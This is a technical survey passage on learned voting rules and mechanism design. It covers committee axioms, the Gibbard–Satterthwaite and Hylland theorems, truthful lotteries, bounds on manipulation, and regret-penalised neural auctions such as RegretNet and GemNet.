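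According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, maximal lotteries randomise only when majorities form a cycle, and in simulations with up to 30 candidates they gave positive probability to fewer than four candidates on average. An electorate that does not accept any randomness still has to give up either the Condorcet axiom or participation.

### Committees and proportional representation

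The axioms so far protect individual voters and candidates. When an election fills several seats, people also want fairness between groups, so that a minority gets a share of the seats. With *n* voters and *k* seats, a group of *n*/*k* voters with similar views has a natural claim to one seat. For example, if 50 voters elect a committee of five, ten such voters could expect one representative.

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* studies 13 axioms for committees. Seven concern candidates with broad support. The Condorcet axiom for committees, for instance, applies when some set of *k* candidates exists such that a majority prefers each of them to each outsider, and requires the rule to elect that set. Six concern groups:

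- *Solid coalitions*: if *n*/*k* voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate gets a seat.
- *Dummett's condition*: if a group large enough for several seats ranks the same candidates on top, one for each seat, all of them get in.
- *Local stability*: no group of *n*/*k* voters all prefer the same outsider to every member of the committee.
- *Justified representation*: if *n*/*k* voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of these voters approves of somebody on the committee.
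- *Extended justified representation* and the *core*: two stronger versions that give larger groups more seats.

Some profiles have no locally stable committee, so no rule can satisfy every axiom. The study therefore measures each rule's violation rate, which is the share of axiom-profile pairs in which the rule violates the axiom.

For each training profile, a computer tried every possible committee and chose the one that violated the fewest axioms. The networks learned to copy that choice, without using an axiom loss. The search works because all 13 axioms can be checked on a single profile, and it is quick because seven candidates allow at most 35 committees of a given size. The networks trained on 25,000 profiles of 50 voters for each combination of committee size, number of candidates and type of simulated preferences.

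The table shows violation rates in per cent for seven candidates, averaged over committee sizes and types of preferences. Borda here elects the *k* candidates with the most points. The single transferable vote elects candidates who reach a quota of votes, transfers their surplus votes, and eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes when nobody reaches the quota.

| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Solid coalitions | Dummett | Local stability |
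|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Borda | 2.1 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8 | 44.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Committee with fewest violations | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Random committee | 23.7 | 84.5 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 41.9 |

The network has the lowest average of any practical rule in the study, but its whole advantage over Borda comes from the Condorcet axiom. Without that axiom, Borda would average about 1.3 per cent and the network 1.7. On the group axioms, Borda does better than the network, and the single transferable vote does far better than both. The single transferable vote is therefore the better choice for a designer who mainly wants minorities represented, despite its poor average. The average also counts some requirements more than once, since the core implies extended justified representation, which implies justified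 representation.

Training on overlapping axioms helped. Networks trained on only six axioms, which together imply the other seven under the study's assumptions, had a violation rate of 6.9 per cent on those six, compared with 2.8 per cent for the networks trained on all 13. The easier axioms probably give useful guidance on profiles where the harder ones conflict.

A much simpler rule can achieve a similar improvement. The researchers started from Borda and had a computer adjust the points for each place to reduce violations. On a mixture of preference types, a short search on 2,000 profiles lowered the average violation rate from 2.2 to about 1.9 per cent. The resulting rules give high points to the first *k* places and much lower points to the rest. Voters can check such a rule by hand, unlike a network with five hidden layers.

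The networks also did worse on real preferences. On elections from the PrefLib archive, the networks trained on the mixture had an average violation rate of 10.2 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for random committees. The researchers attribute the weaker performance to differences between real and simulated voters.

Participatory budgeting extends the problem to projects with different costs, which residents choose by vote within a fixed budget. Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal (2024), in *Learning Aggregation Rules in Participatory Budgeting*, trained Set Transformers on real and simulated votes. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that these networks learned both existing rules and new ones that serve goals such as fair representation.

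### Fairness between groups with a single winner

A rule cannot share a single seat between groups, so fairness to groups can conflict with other goals. Mohsin, Liu and colleagues studied this conflict in *Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules* (2022). Their notion of fairness requires a rule to treat different types of voters equally, and their notions of efficiency include electing the Condorcet winner. According to Hornischer and Terzopoulou, the paper finds a theoretical trade-off between fairness and efficiency, then trains models that compete well with Plurality and Borda.

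The nine-voter election illustrates such a trade-off. Suppose the five voters who rank *a* first belong to one group and the other four to another, and measure satisfaction by the Borda points that each voter gives the winner. If *a* wins, the first group averages 2 points and the second 0. If *b* wins, the averages are 0.8 and 1.75. A rule that satisfies the Condorcet axiom must elect *a*, even though this leaves the larger gap between the groups. A lottery that elects *a* with probability 0.32 and *b* otherwise would give both groups about 1.19 points, but it would elect the Condorcet winner less than a third of the time.

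Differential privacy adds another constraint. Changing one ballot may alter the probability of any result only slightly, so that nobody can work out from the result how a particular person voted. *DeepVoting* reports that Mohsin and colleagues proved a bound on how well a rule can combine group fairness with efficiency under this condition. Differential privacy also conflicts with the Condorcet axiom, even when group fairness is not required. In the nine-voter election, *a* beats *b* by 5 to 4, and if one *abc* voter submits *bac* instead, *b* becomes the Condorcet winner. The axiom then requires the probability of *a* to fall from 1 to 0 because of a single ballot, which differential privacy forbids.

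## Why no learned voting rule can be fully truthful

The results on welfare and axioms all assume that voters submit their true rankings, but in the nine-voter election (4 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cba*), one voter gains by misreporting. If all utilities that sum to 1 are equally likely, the best scoring rule awards 1, 1/3 and 0 points, as derived earlier. On honest ballots, *a* beats *b* by 5 points to 4.67. The *cba* voter likes *a* least and cannot make *c* win, since *c* has only 2.33 points. But if this voter submits *bca*, *b* gets a full point instead of a third and wins by 5.33 to 5. The winner's expected welfare then falls from 3.50 to 3.33.

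Other voters can misreport too. If two of the *abc* voters now submit *acb*, *b* drops to 4.67 points and *a* wins again. Three of the nine ballots are then false, so a rule that maximises welfare for the reported preferences may not maximise it for the true ones.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that almost every voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem has four premises:

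1. Single winner: the rule names exactly one winner on every profile, without using chance.
2. Three possible winners: at least three candidates each win on some profile.
3. Unrestricted ballots: each voter may have, and submit, any ranking of the candidates.
4. Strategyproofness: no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit.

A rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. With a tie-break, the scoring rule above meets the first three and has no dictator, so it must violate the fourth.

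The proof is short for two voters and three candidates, each of whom can win. Suppose the rule is strategyproof. Then a voter who changes their ballot can change the winner from *x* to another candidate only by moving some candidate from below *x* to above *x*. Suppose instead that the winner changes from *x* to *y* without such a move. If the old ballot ranks *y* above *x*, a voter with that ranking gains by submitting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranks *y* below *x*, so does the new one, and a voter with the new ranking gains by submitting the old ballot.

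The Pareto axiom follows. Each candidate *x* wins on some profile, and still wins if every voter moves *x* to the top and then reorders the rest. So *x* wins whenever everyone ranks *x* first. Suppose *y* wins although everyone prefers *x* to *y*. If all voters move *x* to first place and *y* to second, *y* must still win. But *x* must also win, because everyone now ranks *x* first, which is a contradiction.

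Suppose voter 1 submits *abc* and voter 2 submits *bac*. Pareto excludes *c*. Assume *a* wins; if *b* wins instead, the same argument applies with the voters' roles swapped. If voter 2 switches to *bca*, Pareto still excludes *c*, and *b* cannot win, because a voter whose true ranking is *bac* would then gain by making this switch. So *a* still wins, even though voter 2 now ranks *a* last. A voter whose true ranking is *bca* would prefer any other winner, so under a truthful rule no further change to voter 2's ballot can make *a* lose. Voter 1 can therefore always make *a* win by ranking *a* first.

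Voter 1 has the same power over *c*. Suppose the ballots are *cab* and *bca*. Pareto excludes *a*, and *b* cannot win, since voter 1 would rather submit *abc* and get *a*. So *c* wins, and still wins if voter 1 switches to *cba*. If voter 2 then switches to *bac*, Pareto again excludes *a*, and *b* cannot win, since a voter 2 whose true ranking is *bca* would then submit *bac* to get *b*. So *c* wins even though voter 2 ranks it last. The same argument with *b* and *c* exchanged gives the result for *b*, so voter 1 is a dictator. Longer proofs cover more voters and candidates.

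### What training can change

A trained network that elects its most probable candidate and breaks ties by a fixed rule is a function from profiles to winners. The theorem covers every such function, however the designer found it. Of the roughly 10¹⁰³ single-winner rules for three voters and three candidates, only the dictatorships of voters 1, 2 and 3 are strategyproof and can elect every candidate. Training only changes which of the 10¹⁰³ rules the network implements. More data or a larger network can reduce the number of profiles where some voter gains by lying, but cannot bring it to zero unless the rule becomes a dictatorship or has fewer than three possible winners.

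A network that always elects the same candidate is perfectly truthful, so a low measured gain from lying means little unless the rule responds to the ballots. An anonymous network with two or more voters cannot be a dictatorship, so if at least three candidates can win, some voter can gain by lying in at least one profile.

Asking voters for utilities instead of rankings does not let a single-winner rule avoid the theorem. Suppose two sets of utilities that a voter could report imply the same ranking but lead to different winners. A voter with that ranking would always report whichever set elects the candidate they prefer, even if their true utilities were the other set. A strategyproof rule must therefore depend only on the rankings, which is the case the theorem covers.

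### Truthful lotteries on rankings

Lotteries violate the first premise, and some truthful lotteries treat voters equally. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) identified all truthful lottery rules for ballots that rank the candidates without ties. A lottery rule is truthful, or "strategyproof" in his terms, if no false ballot raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the voter's ranking.

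Gibbard proved that every strategyproof voting rule chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, among *unilateral* and *duple* rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot, and a duple rule only ever elects one of two fixed candidates. Each of these rules must also meet two conditions: moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers that candidate's probability of winning, and swapping two adjacent candidates on a ballot changes only their probabilities. Conversely, every such mixture is strategyproof.

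The second condition holds because a truthful rule must work for any utilities that fit a voter's ranking. Suppose a false ballot raises the total probability of a voter's top two candidates. A voter who values both at nearly 1 and the other candidates at nearly 0 then gains by lying. So under a truthful rule, reordering candidates within the top two, or below them, cannot change the top two's combined probability. The same argument applies to every cut-off on the ballot, so swapping two neighbouring candidates can only move probability between them. Gibbard shows that the amount moved is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the voter's own ballot and one that depends only on how all the voters order the two candidates. The first part leads to the unilateral rules and the second to the duple rules.

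His examples include random dictatorship and a rule that draws two candidates and holds a majority vote between them. For the nine voters, the table compares these two rules with electing *a* and with a lottery that gives each candidate a probability proportional to their points under the welfare-optimal scoring rule. That lottery is also truthful, because it is equivalent to drawing a voter and then a place on that voter's ballot.

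| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | Expected welfare | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-optimal scoring rule, honest ballots | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | no |
| The same rule after the *cba* voter's lie | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.33 | no |
| Majority vote between a random pair | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 3.44 | yes |
| Random dictatorship | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.30 | yes |
| Lottery in proportion to points | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 3.18 | yes |

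On these ballots, two of the three truthful lotteries give lower expected welfare than the scoring rule does after the lie. Requiring truthfulness can therefore reduce welfare more than the manipulation it prevents. The random pair does well here, but even if every voter ranks *a* first, it elects someone else one time in three, when it draws *b* and *c*.

The Pareto condition forbids electing a candidate whom everyone ranks below some rival, which removes all the duple rules. Gibbard shows that with at least three candidates, any strategyproof rule that meets this condition must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the dictator. If we also require that no other lottery would be better for every voter, only an ordinary dictatorship remains.

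Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, illustrate a drawback of random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter. Their example has 1,000 voters and 1,001 candidates. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining candidate second. Random dictatorship never elects this shared second choice. Suppose each voter values their favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and the other candidates at 0. Electing the second choice would give every voter a utility of 0.9, while random dictatorship gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001.

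### Truthful lotteries on utilities

The shared second choice loses because rankings do not record how much voters like it. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that asking voters for utilities does not solve the problem. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. The theorem assumes that there are at least three candidates and that each voter has a single favourite. Each voter gives the worst candidate a utility of 0, the best a utility of 1, and the others any values in between. The rule turns these utilities into a lottery over candidates, and voters compare lotteries by expected utility. If the rule is strategyproof and is certain to elect a candidate who is everyone's favourite, it is a random dictatorship.

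Unanimity, the condition that a candidate whom everyone likes best must win, is essential. Without it, a designer could pick a voter at random and, whatever that voter's ranking, offer a choice between *b* for certain and a coin toss between *a* and *c*. That rule is truthful and responds to utilities, but a candidate whom everyone likes best can lose.

The theorem also requires utilities that can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Dutta and colleagues construct a truthful rule for two voters and three candidates when utilities are multiples of some step η. If the voters have opposite rankings and both value the middle candidate at 0.5 or more, that candidate can win with probability up to η/(1 + η). This maximum is 1/3 for a step of 1/2 and 1/5 for a step of 1/4, and it falls to zero as the step shrinks. A coarse rating scale would therefore help only if voters' actual utilities were just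 as coarse.

Similar results hold in related settings. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, reports that when voters may be indifferent between candidates, the only reasonable truthful lotteries are weak forms of random dictatorship. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) also finds that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity.

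### Which theorem applies to a network

The theorem that applies depends on what the network receives and how the designer turns its lottery into a winner.

| How the winner is chosen | Ballots | Theorem | Truthful rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable candidate | rankings or utilities | Gibbard–Satterthwaite | dictatorships, and rules with at most two possible winners |
| Random draw from the lottery | rankings | Gibbard, 1977 | mixtures of unilateral and duple rules |
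| Random draw, with unanimity | utilities | Hylland, 1980 | random dictatorships |

Li and colleagues summarise the theorems of Gibbard and Hylland by saying that a rule is a dictatorship, has only two candidates or is open to manipulation. This summary is correct for a network that elects its most probable candidate, but it omits random dictatorship, which is truthful and chooses the winner by lottery. Electing the most probable candidate under random dictatorship gives Plurality, which voters can manipulate.

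Drawing the winner from a softmax does not make a network truthful either. If the welfare-optimal points are the logits, honest ballots give *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.04. If the *cba* voter submits *bca* instead, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.57 and 0.01. Under a truthful rule, swapping *b* and *c* on this ballot could not change the probability of *a*, but here it falls by 0.15. If the voter's utilities for *c*, *b* and *a* are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.197 to 0.214.

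### How closely can a truthful lottery follow a known rule?

A designer who wants truthfulness could look for the truthful lottery closest to a familiar rule. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) takes the winner's expected score under the familiar rule and divides it by the highest score any candidate receives. He measures closeness by this ratio on the profile where it is lowest.

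For Plurality, the best achievable share shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of candidates. Random dictatorship attains this rate. Its guaranteed share, derived from the bound in the proof, is 2/(1 + √*m*), which is 2/3 with four candidates and 1/2 with nine. With nine candidates, the winner's expected number of first places may therefore be half the Plurality winner's.

For Borda, electing each candidate with probability proportional to their points guarantees slightly more than half of the top score on average, about 0.56 with ten candidates. But ignoring the ballots and choosing a candidate uniformly at random guarantees half, and no truthful lottery does much better when there are many candidates. Copeland is similar, with the random-pair rule guaranteeing slightly more than half. For Maximin, the guarantee falls at least as fast as 1/*m*, where *m* is the number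 of candidates. A candidate's Maximin score depends on a single head-to-head comparison, and a randomly drawn pair is usually a different one.

Procaccia concludes that it is hard to answer yes to the title's question, but he points out that the proportional lotteries behave more sensibly than random choice. The random-pair rule, for example, never elects a candidate who loses to every rival.

### Restricting preferences

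Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, name payments and restricted preferences as the two best-known ways around the theorem. The usual restriction is that preferences are single-peaked. The candidates lie on a line, like possible levels of a tax, and each voter has a favourite point, the peak. On each side of the peak, the voter prefers closer candidates to those further away.

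Under the median rule, voters report only their peaks, and the middle peak wins. A voter whose peak is left of the median can move the median only by reporting a peak to its right, which pushes the result further from the voter's own peak, so lying never helps. With an odd number of voters, the median is also the Condorcet winner.

In 1980 Moulin described a larger family of truthful rules, which add fixed votes, often called phantoms, before taking the median. If the *acb* voter in the nine-voter election had the ranking *abc* instead, all preferences would be single-peaked on the line *a*–*b*–*c*, with five peaks at *a*, three at *b* and one at *c*. The plain median would be *a*, even if the *cba* voter reported *b*. With eight phantoms at *b*, the median of the 17 votes would be *b*, and *a* would win only if all nine voters had their peak at *a*. The designer can therefore favour compromise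 candidates without losing truthfulness, and a network can learn where to place the phantoms.

The restriction has to hold for every voter, because even one exception can give a voter a reason to lie. Suppose two voters report the peaks *a* and *b*, and a third has the ranking *cab*. If the third voter honestly reports *c*, the rule elects *b*, this voter's last choice. Reporting *a* elects *a* instead. The original election is not single-peaked on any line, since each candidate is someone's last choice. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) calls the permitted class of preferences very restricted. The restriction suits votes on a tax rate or the site of a school better than elections in which voters care about several issues.

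### Charging voters for their influence

With payments, the designer does not have to restrict voters' preferences, provided that voters value outcomes in money. The rule elects the candidate with the highest total reported welfare and charges each voter for the loss their report imposes on the others. A voter's utility after the charge then equals total welfare minus an amount the voter cannot affect, so each voter wants the rule to elect the candidate who truly maximizes welfare.

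Suppose the nine voters value their first, second and third choices at 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18 of a unit of money. The *cba* voter could make *b* win by exaggerating, but would then have to pay 1/3, the total amount by which the other eight prefer *a* to *b*. Having *b* win instead of *a* is worth only 1/6 to this voter, so lying would now leave the voter worse off.

However, the honest supporters of *a* have to pay, because *b* would win if any one of them were absent. Each *abc* voter pays 1/6 and the *acb* voter pays 1/3, for a total of 1 unit, although electing *a* instead of *b* adds only 0.17 to welfare. If the money goes to someone outside the group, society loses nothing. If it is wasted, the group would have been better off electing *b* without payments. Returning the money to voters can restore the incentive to lie if a voter's refund depends on their own report.

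Payments also make truthful rules possible for other goals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes Rochet's theorem that payments can make a rule truthful exactly when the rule is cyclically monotone. A rule is cyclically monotone if, when the other voters' reports are held fixed, no reshuffling of the outcomes among one voter's possible types would raise the types' total utility. Learned mechanisms have advanced further in auctions partly because auctions already involve money. In a public election, payments would give more influence to people for whom money matters less.

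### Honesty on average

The designer can also weaken the fourth premise to Bayes–Nash truthfulness, under which honesty need only be best on average. Any scoring rule with symmetric tie-breaking meets this condition if each voter's beliefs about the other ballots are symmetric across candidates, as they are under impartial culture. A candidate's chance of winning then depends only on where the voter places that candidate, and a higher place never lowers it. The voter therefore does best with an honest ballot, which gives the favourite the best chance, the second choice the next best, and so on.

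Boutilier and colleagues proved that a scoring rule maximises expected welfare under conditions that imply this symmetry. In their model, then, the optimal rule is truthful on average, so welfare and honesty do not conflict. They conflict again once voters know something about the candidates' chances, and most voters in a real election have seen a poll. If a poll convinces the *cba* voter that *c* cannot win, submitting *bca* is at least as good as voting honestly, however the others vote, because it gives *b* more points against *a*.

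### Small gains

Another possibility is to tolerate small gains from lying. Birrell and Pass scale utilities between 0 and 1 and require that no false ballot raise a voter's expected utility by more than some amount ε. With a fixed number of candidates and *n* voters, only Gibbard's mixtures qualify when ε is much smaller than 1/*n*, but when ε is much larger, a lottery that meets the requirement can approximate any single-winner rule.

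The construction adds noise by turning the original voting rule into a lottery. For each candidate, the designer counts how many ballots would have to change for that candidate to win under the original rule. The candidate's chance of being elected falls steadily as this number rises and reaches zero at a cut-off. With 100 million voters, three candidates and ε = 0.001, the lottery always elects someone who could have won under the original rule if at most 12,500 ballots had been different. If only the original winner meets that condition, the lottery elects that candidate.

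For nine voters the method is useless, because noise strong enough to hide one ballot also hides the result. Its protection against groups is also weak, because the bound on the members' average gain grows in proportion to the group's size. At ε = 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing against 1,000 voters acting together, and parties can easily coordinate that many.

### Is manipulation rare or hard to find?

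A manipulable rule might still be safe in practice if voters could not work out how to manipulate it. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this defence in 1989, and later work showed that finding a useful lie under the single transferable vote is NP-hard. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, with many candidates. With three candidates a voter has only five false ballots to try, and with five candidates only 119, so someone with a copy of a trained network can test them all in moments.

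A stronger defence would be a rule under which profitable lies hardly ever exist, but a series of theorems limits how rare they can be. All of them assume impartial culture and use ε for a rule's distance from being non-manipulable, which is roughly the share of profiles on which the winner would have to change to make it so. Friedgut and colleagues proved the first such bound, for three candidates. They show that if lies rarely succeed, the choice between *a* and *b* depends little on where voters rank *c*, which is close to Arrow's independence condition. From such a rule they construct a pairwise comparison method that satisfies independence exactly and rarely produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem then implies that the original rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always elects one of two candidates.

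*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covers neutral rules with four or more candidates. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes the neutrality requirement. The table gives the lower bounds, where *C* and *C*′ are constants.

| Result | Rules covered | What the bound limits | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 candidates, neutral | chance that a random voter's random ballot is a profitable lie | *C*′ε²/*n* |
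| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 candidates, any | the same | *C*ε⁶/*n* |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more, neutral | share of profiles where some voter can gain | ε²/(10⁴*n*³*m*³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more, any | the same | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*m*¹⁶⁶) |

These bounds shrink only polynomially as the electorate grows, so no rule far from the non-manipulable ones can make profitable lies exponentially rare. Such lies need not be hard to find either. Isaksson and colleagues show that randomly reordering four neighbouring candidates on a random voter's ballot produces one with a probability that also shrinks only polynomially.

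However, the bounds are almost useless as estimates of actual risk. For nine voters and three candidates, Mossel and Rácz's bound is below one profile in 10¹⁸², but there are only about ten million profiles, so the original theorem's guarantee of at least one manipulable profile is stronger. For a million voters and four candidates, the bound for neutral rules is below one in 10⁴⁰. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they aimed only for polynomial dependence. The constant *C* in the second row is also extremely small.

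Actual rates are much higher than these bounds, but they can still fall as the number of voters grows. Friedgut and colleagues note that under Plurality, the share of profiles in which a single voter can gain by lying is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, because the leading candidates must be almost tied. With three candidates and a million voters, that is on the order of one profile in a thousand. A lone voter in a large election can therefore rarely gain by lying, and the greater danger comes from groups that share information and change their ballots together.

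Real ballots are also far from uniform, which can make manipulation either more or less common. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such bound can hold for every distribution, because for any rule one could choose a distribution that covers only its non-manipulable profiles. So although training cannot eliminate the profiles that reward lying, it may be able to confine them to elections that seldom occur. This protection depends on voters' preferences staying close to those the designer assumed.

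## Training rules to resist misreporting

A designer who cannot remove every profitable lie can still try to make lies rarer, less rewarding or less harmful. One approach adds the gain from lying to the training loss. Another restricts the network to rules under which nobody can gain by lying, whatever the network's weights. Researchers developed both approaches mostly for auctions, facility location and matching. For voting, Li and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the rule on elections where simulated voters lie for their own benefit.

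### A penalty on regret

In an auction, a bidder's utility is the value of the items they receive minus what they pay. Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how a seller can earn the most from a truthful auction of one item, but the general problem is still unsolved for two bidders and two items. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained networks to find such auctions. In RegretNet, their design, one network takes the bids and outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. A second network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value they reported for their share. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than the items are worth to them.

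Nothing in this design makes honesty the best policy, so training has to lower each bidder's regret:

```
regret(i)  =  average over the bidders' true values of

   ( max over false bids of  i's utility with the false bid )
   −  i's utility with the honest bid
```

The other bids are the same in both terms, and the true values determine both utilities. Voters' regret has the same form. In the nine-voter election (4 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cba*), the *cba* voter can make *b* win under the welfare-optimal scoring rule by lying, and has a regret of 1/6 with the average utilities used earlier. Every other voter has zero regret.

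RegretNet's training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 sets of values for the bidders.
2. For each bidder in each set, start from some false bid and adjust it 25 times in the direction that raises the bidder's utility.
3. Use the gain from the resulting false bid as the bidder's regret, and compute the loss.
4. Hold the false bids fixed and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss.
5. After every 100 batches, increase the weight λ on each bidder's regret.

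The loss and the update of λ are:

```
loss  =  − revenue  +  sum over i of λ(i) · regret(i)
         +  (ρ/2) · ( sum over i of regret(i) )²

λ(i)  ←  λ(i) + ρ · regret(i)
```

With a fixed penalty, training would leave some regret wherever the extra revenue outweighed the penalty, and the designer would have to guess a penalty that was high enough. Here the penalty weight λ keeps rising as long as any regret remains. In the experiments, training mainly raised revenue at first and lowered regret later.

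With one bidder and two items, each worth a uniform random amount between 0 and 1, the best truthful auction earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet earned 0.554, with a measured regret below 0.001. Dütting and colleagues explain that this remaining regret lets RegretNet exceed the truthful optimum. They also tried the original linear program on two bidders and three items, with five possible values per item. The program took 69 hours, and rounding real values to the nearest listed ones left a regret of 0.019. RegretNet took about nine hours and brought regret below 0.001.

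Even when average regret is low, voters can still gain a lot from misreporting on a few profiles. An average regret of 0.001 could mean a gain of 0.001 on every profile or a gain of 1 on one profile in a thousand.

### Why a weak search understates regret

Dütting and colleagues prove that with enough training data, the average regret on the sample is close to the average regret on new profiles. The theorem defines regret using the best of all possible false bids, but in practice regret is computed from the best false bid a search has found. The computed regret is therefore a lower bound on the true regret. It can be well below the true value, because a bidder's utility may have many local peaks as a function of the false bid, and a search that climbs from one starting point may stop at a low one.

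*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for RegretNet and two successors, ALGnet and RegretFormer. ALGnet treats training as a game between an auctioneer and a misreporter, and RegretFormer uses attention layers like those in language models. The effort spent searching for lies differed greatly across the original tests. The table is for three bidders and ten items.

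| Network | Original search | Reported regret | Regret after better search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 300 starts, 300 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 1 start, 1,000 steps | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original regret estimate agrees with the better one, ALGnet's was a third of it, and RegretFormer's was too low by a factor of about 70. According to You and colleagues, RegretFormer probably earned far more than its rivals because it was not truthful, although the low estimate had made it look only slightly untruthful. Other networks could have the same problem, because training reduces only the regret that the search finds and can therefore settle on a network whose profitable lies are hard for that search to find.

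The regret reported for ALGnet, 0.0016, was provably too low. If a bidder may misstate the value of only one item, a computer can try a thousand possible values for that item. True regret is the gain from the best lie of any kind, so it must be at least as large as the gain from the best single-item lie found this way, which was 0.0022. You et al. then used the best single-item lies as starting points for the full search. With five bidders and ten items, this took 1.2 hours and gave the same answer as a search from random starts that took 217 hours.

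A voting rule for rankings is easier to check, because with few candidates a computer can try every false ballot and find the exact regret on any given profile. But with ten candidates there are about 3.6 million false ballots, and the number of combinations grows quickly if several voters lie together, so exact checking becomes difficult again with many candidates or organised groups of voters.

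### Menus: truthful whatever the weights

RochetNet, also by Dütting and colleagues, needs no search for lies, but it works only for a single bidder. The network is a menu. Each option *j* gives the bidder certain probabilities *w*(*j*) of receiving the items, at a price *t*(*j*), and the bidder may also take nothing and pay nothing. If *v* is the list of the bidder's values for the items, the utility from the best option is

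```
u(v)  =  max( 0,  max over j of ( w(j) · v − t(j) ) )
```

The rule gives the bidder the menu option that is best according to the bidder's report. A false report can only lead to a different option on the same menu, which cannot be better for the bidder than the one a truthful report gets. The rule is therefore exactly truthful for any weights, even before training.

Suppose a menu offers one item for 0.5, or a half chance of getting it for 0.2. A bidder who values the item at 0.7 gains 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 from buying it outright and 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15 from the half chance, so an honest report leads to the outright purchase. Reporting 0.5 would lead to the half chance, which is worth less to this bidder. The slope of the utility function *u* is the probability of getting the item, which rises from 0 to 0.5 at a value of 0.4 and to 1 at a value of 0.6. A function whose slope never falls is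 convex. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a rule for one bidder is truthful exactly when it produces a convex utility function that also never falls and never rises too steeply. A maximum of straight lines always has this shape, and with enough lines it can approximate any such function, so RochetNet can come close to any truthful rule for one bidder.

With 1,000 options, RochetNet earned 0.550 in the two-item example, the same as the known optimum. Training took less than ten minutes.

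With several bidders, each needs a separate menu, which may depend on the other bids but not on that bidder's own bid. Every truthful auction can be described this way. However, two bidders may choose options that contain the same item. Reducing everybody's share when this happens would break truthfulness, because a bidder's report affects the other bidders' menus and therefore their choices, which would then affect how much the bidder's own share is reduced.

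*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves this in two stages. During training, the loss penalises bidders' choices that together allocate an item more than once, which makes such conflicts rare but doesn't eliminate them. After training, a series of optimisation problems adjusts the prices for a grid of possible bidder values, until every bidder prefers some option that is compatible with the others' choices. The adjustments leave a safety margin large enough to cover all values between the grid points, because the network's outputs can change only at a limited rate. A solution always exists, since in the worst case prices can rise until bidders prefer to buy nothing.

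GemNet is exactly truthful but earns slightly less than RegretNet, which is not exactly truthful. It consistently earns more than affine maximisers, an older family of truthful auctions. These choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of reported values plus a fixed bonus, and charge bidders roughly for the loss they impose on others. Affine maximisers are truthful for any weights and bonuses, but some of the best auctions are outside the family. GemNet's drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With two bidders and two items, a grid of 100 by 100 values gives 10,000 optimisation problems. Wang and colleagues found that 3,527 of them needed solving, and they cut the time for each from almost three hours to about a second. The number of problems grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

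Menus also help to explain why elections are harder. The other voters' ballots determine a voter's menu, which is the set of candidates that voter can still elect. A truthful rule must elect the voter's favourite from this menu. Because there is only one winner, every voter's favourite from their own menu must be the same candidate. An auction designer can change prices until the bidders' choices are compatible, but an election without payments has no prices to change.

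### Networks built from medians

Restricting preferences is another way to ensure that all voters like the same outcome best among those on their menus. Suppose three voters have single-peaked preferences on a line, with peaks at 2, 4 and 7, and the median wins. Given the other two reports, the voter at 4 can obtain any point from 2 to 7, the voter at 2 any point from 4 to 7, and the voter at 7 any point from 2 to 4. All three like 4 best among the points they can obtain.

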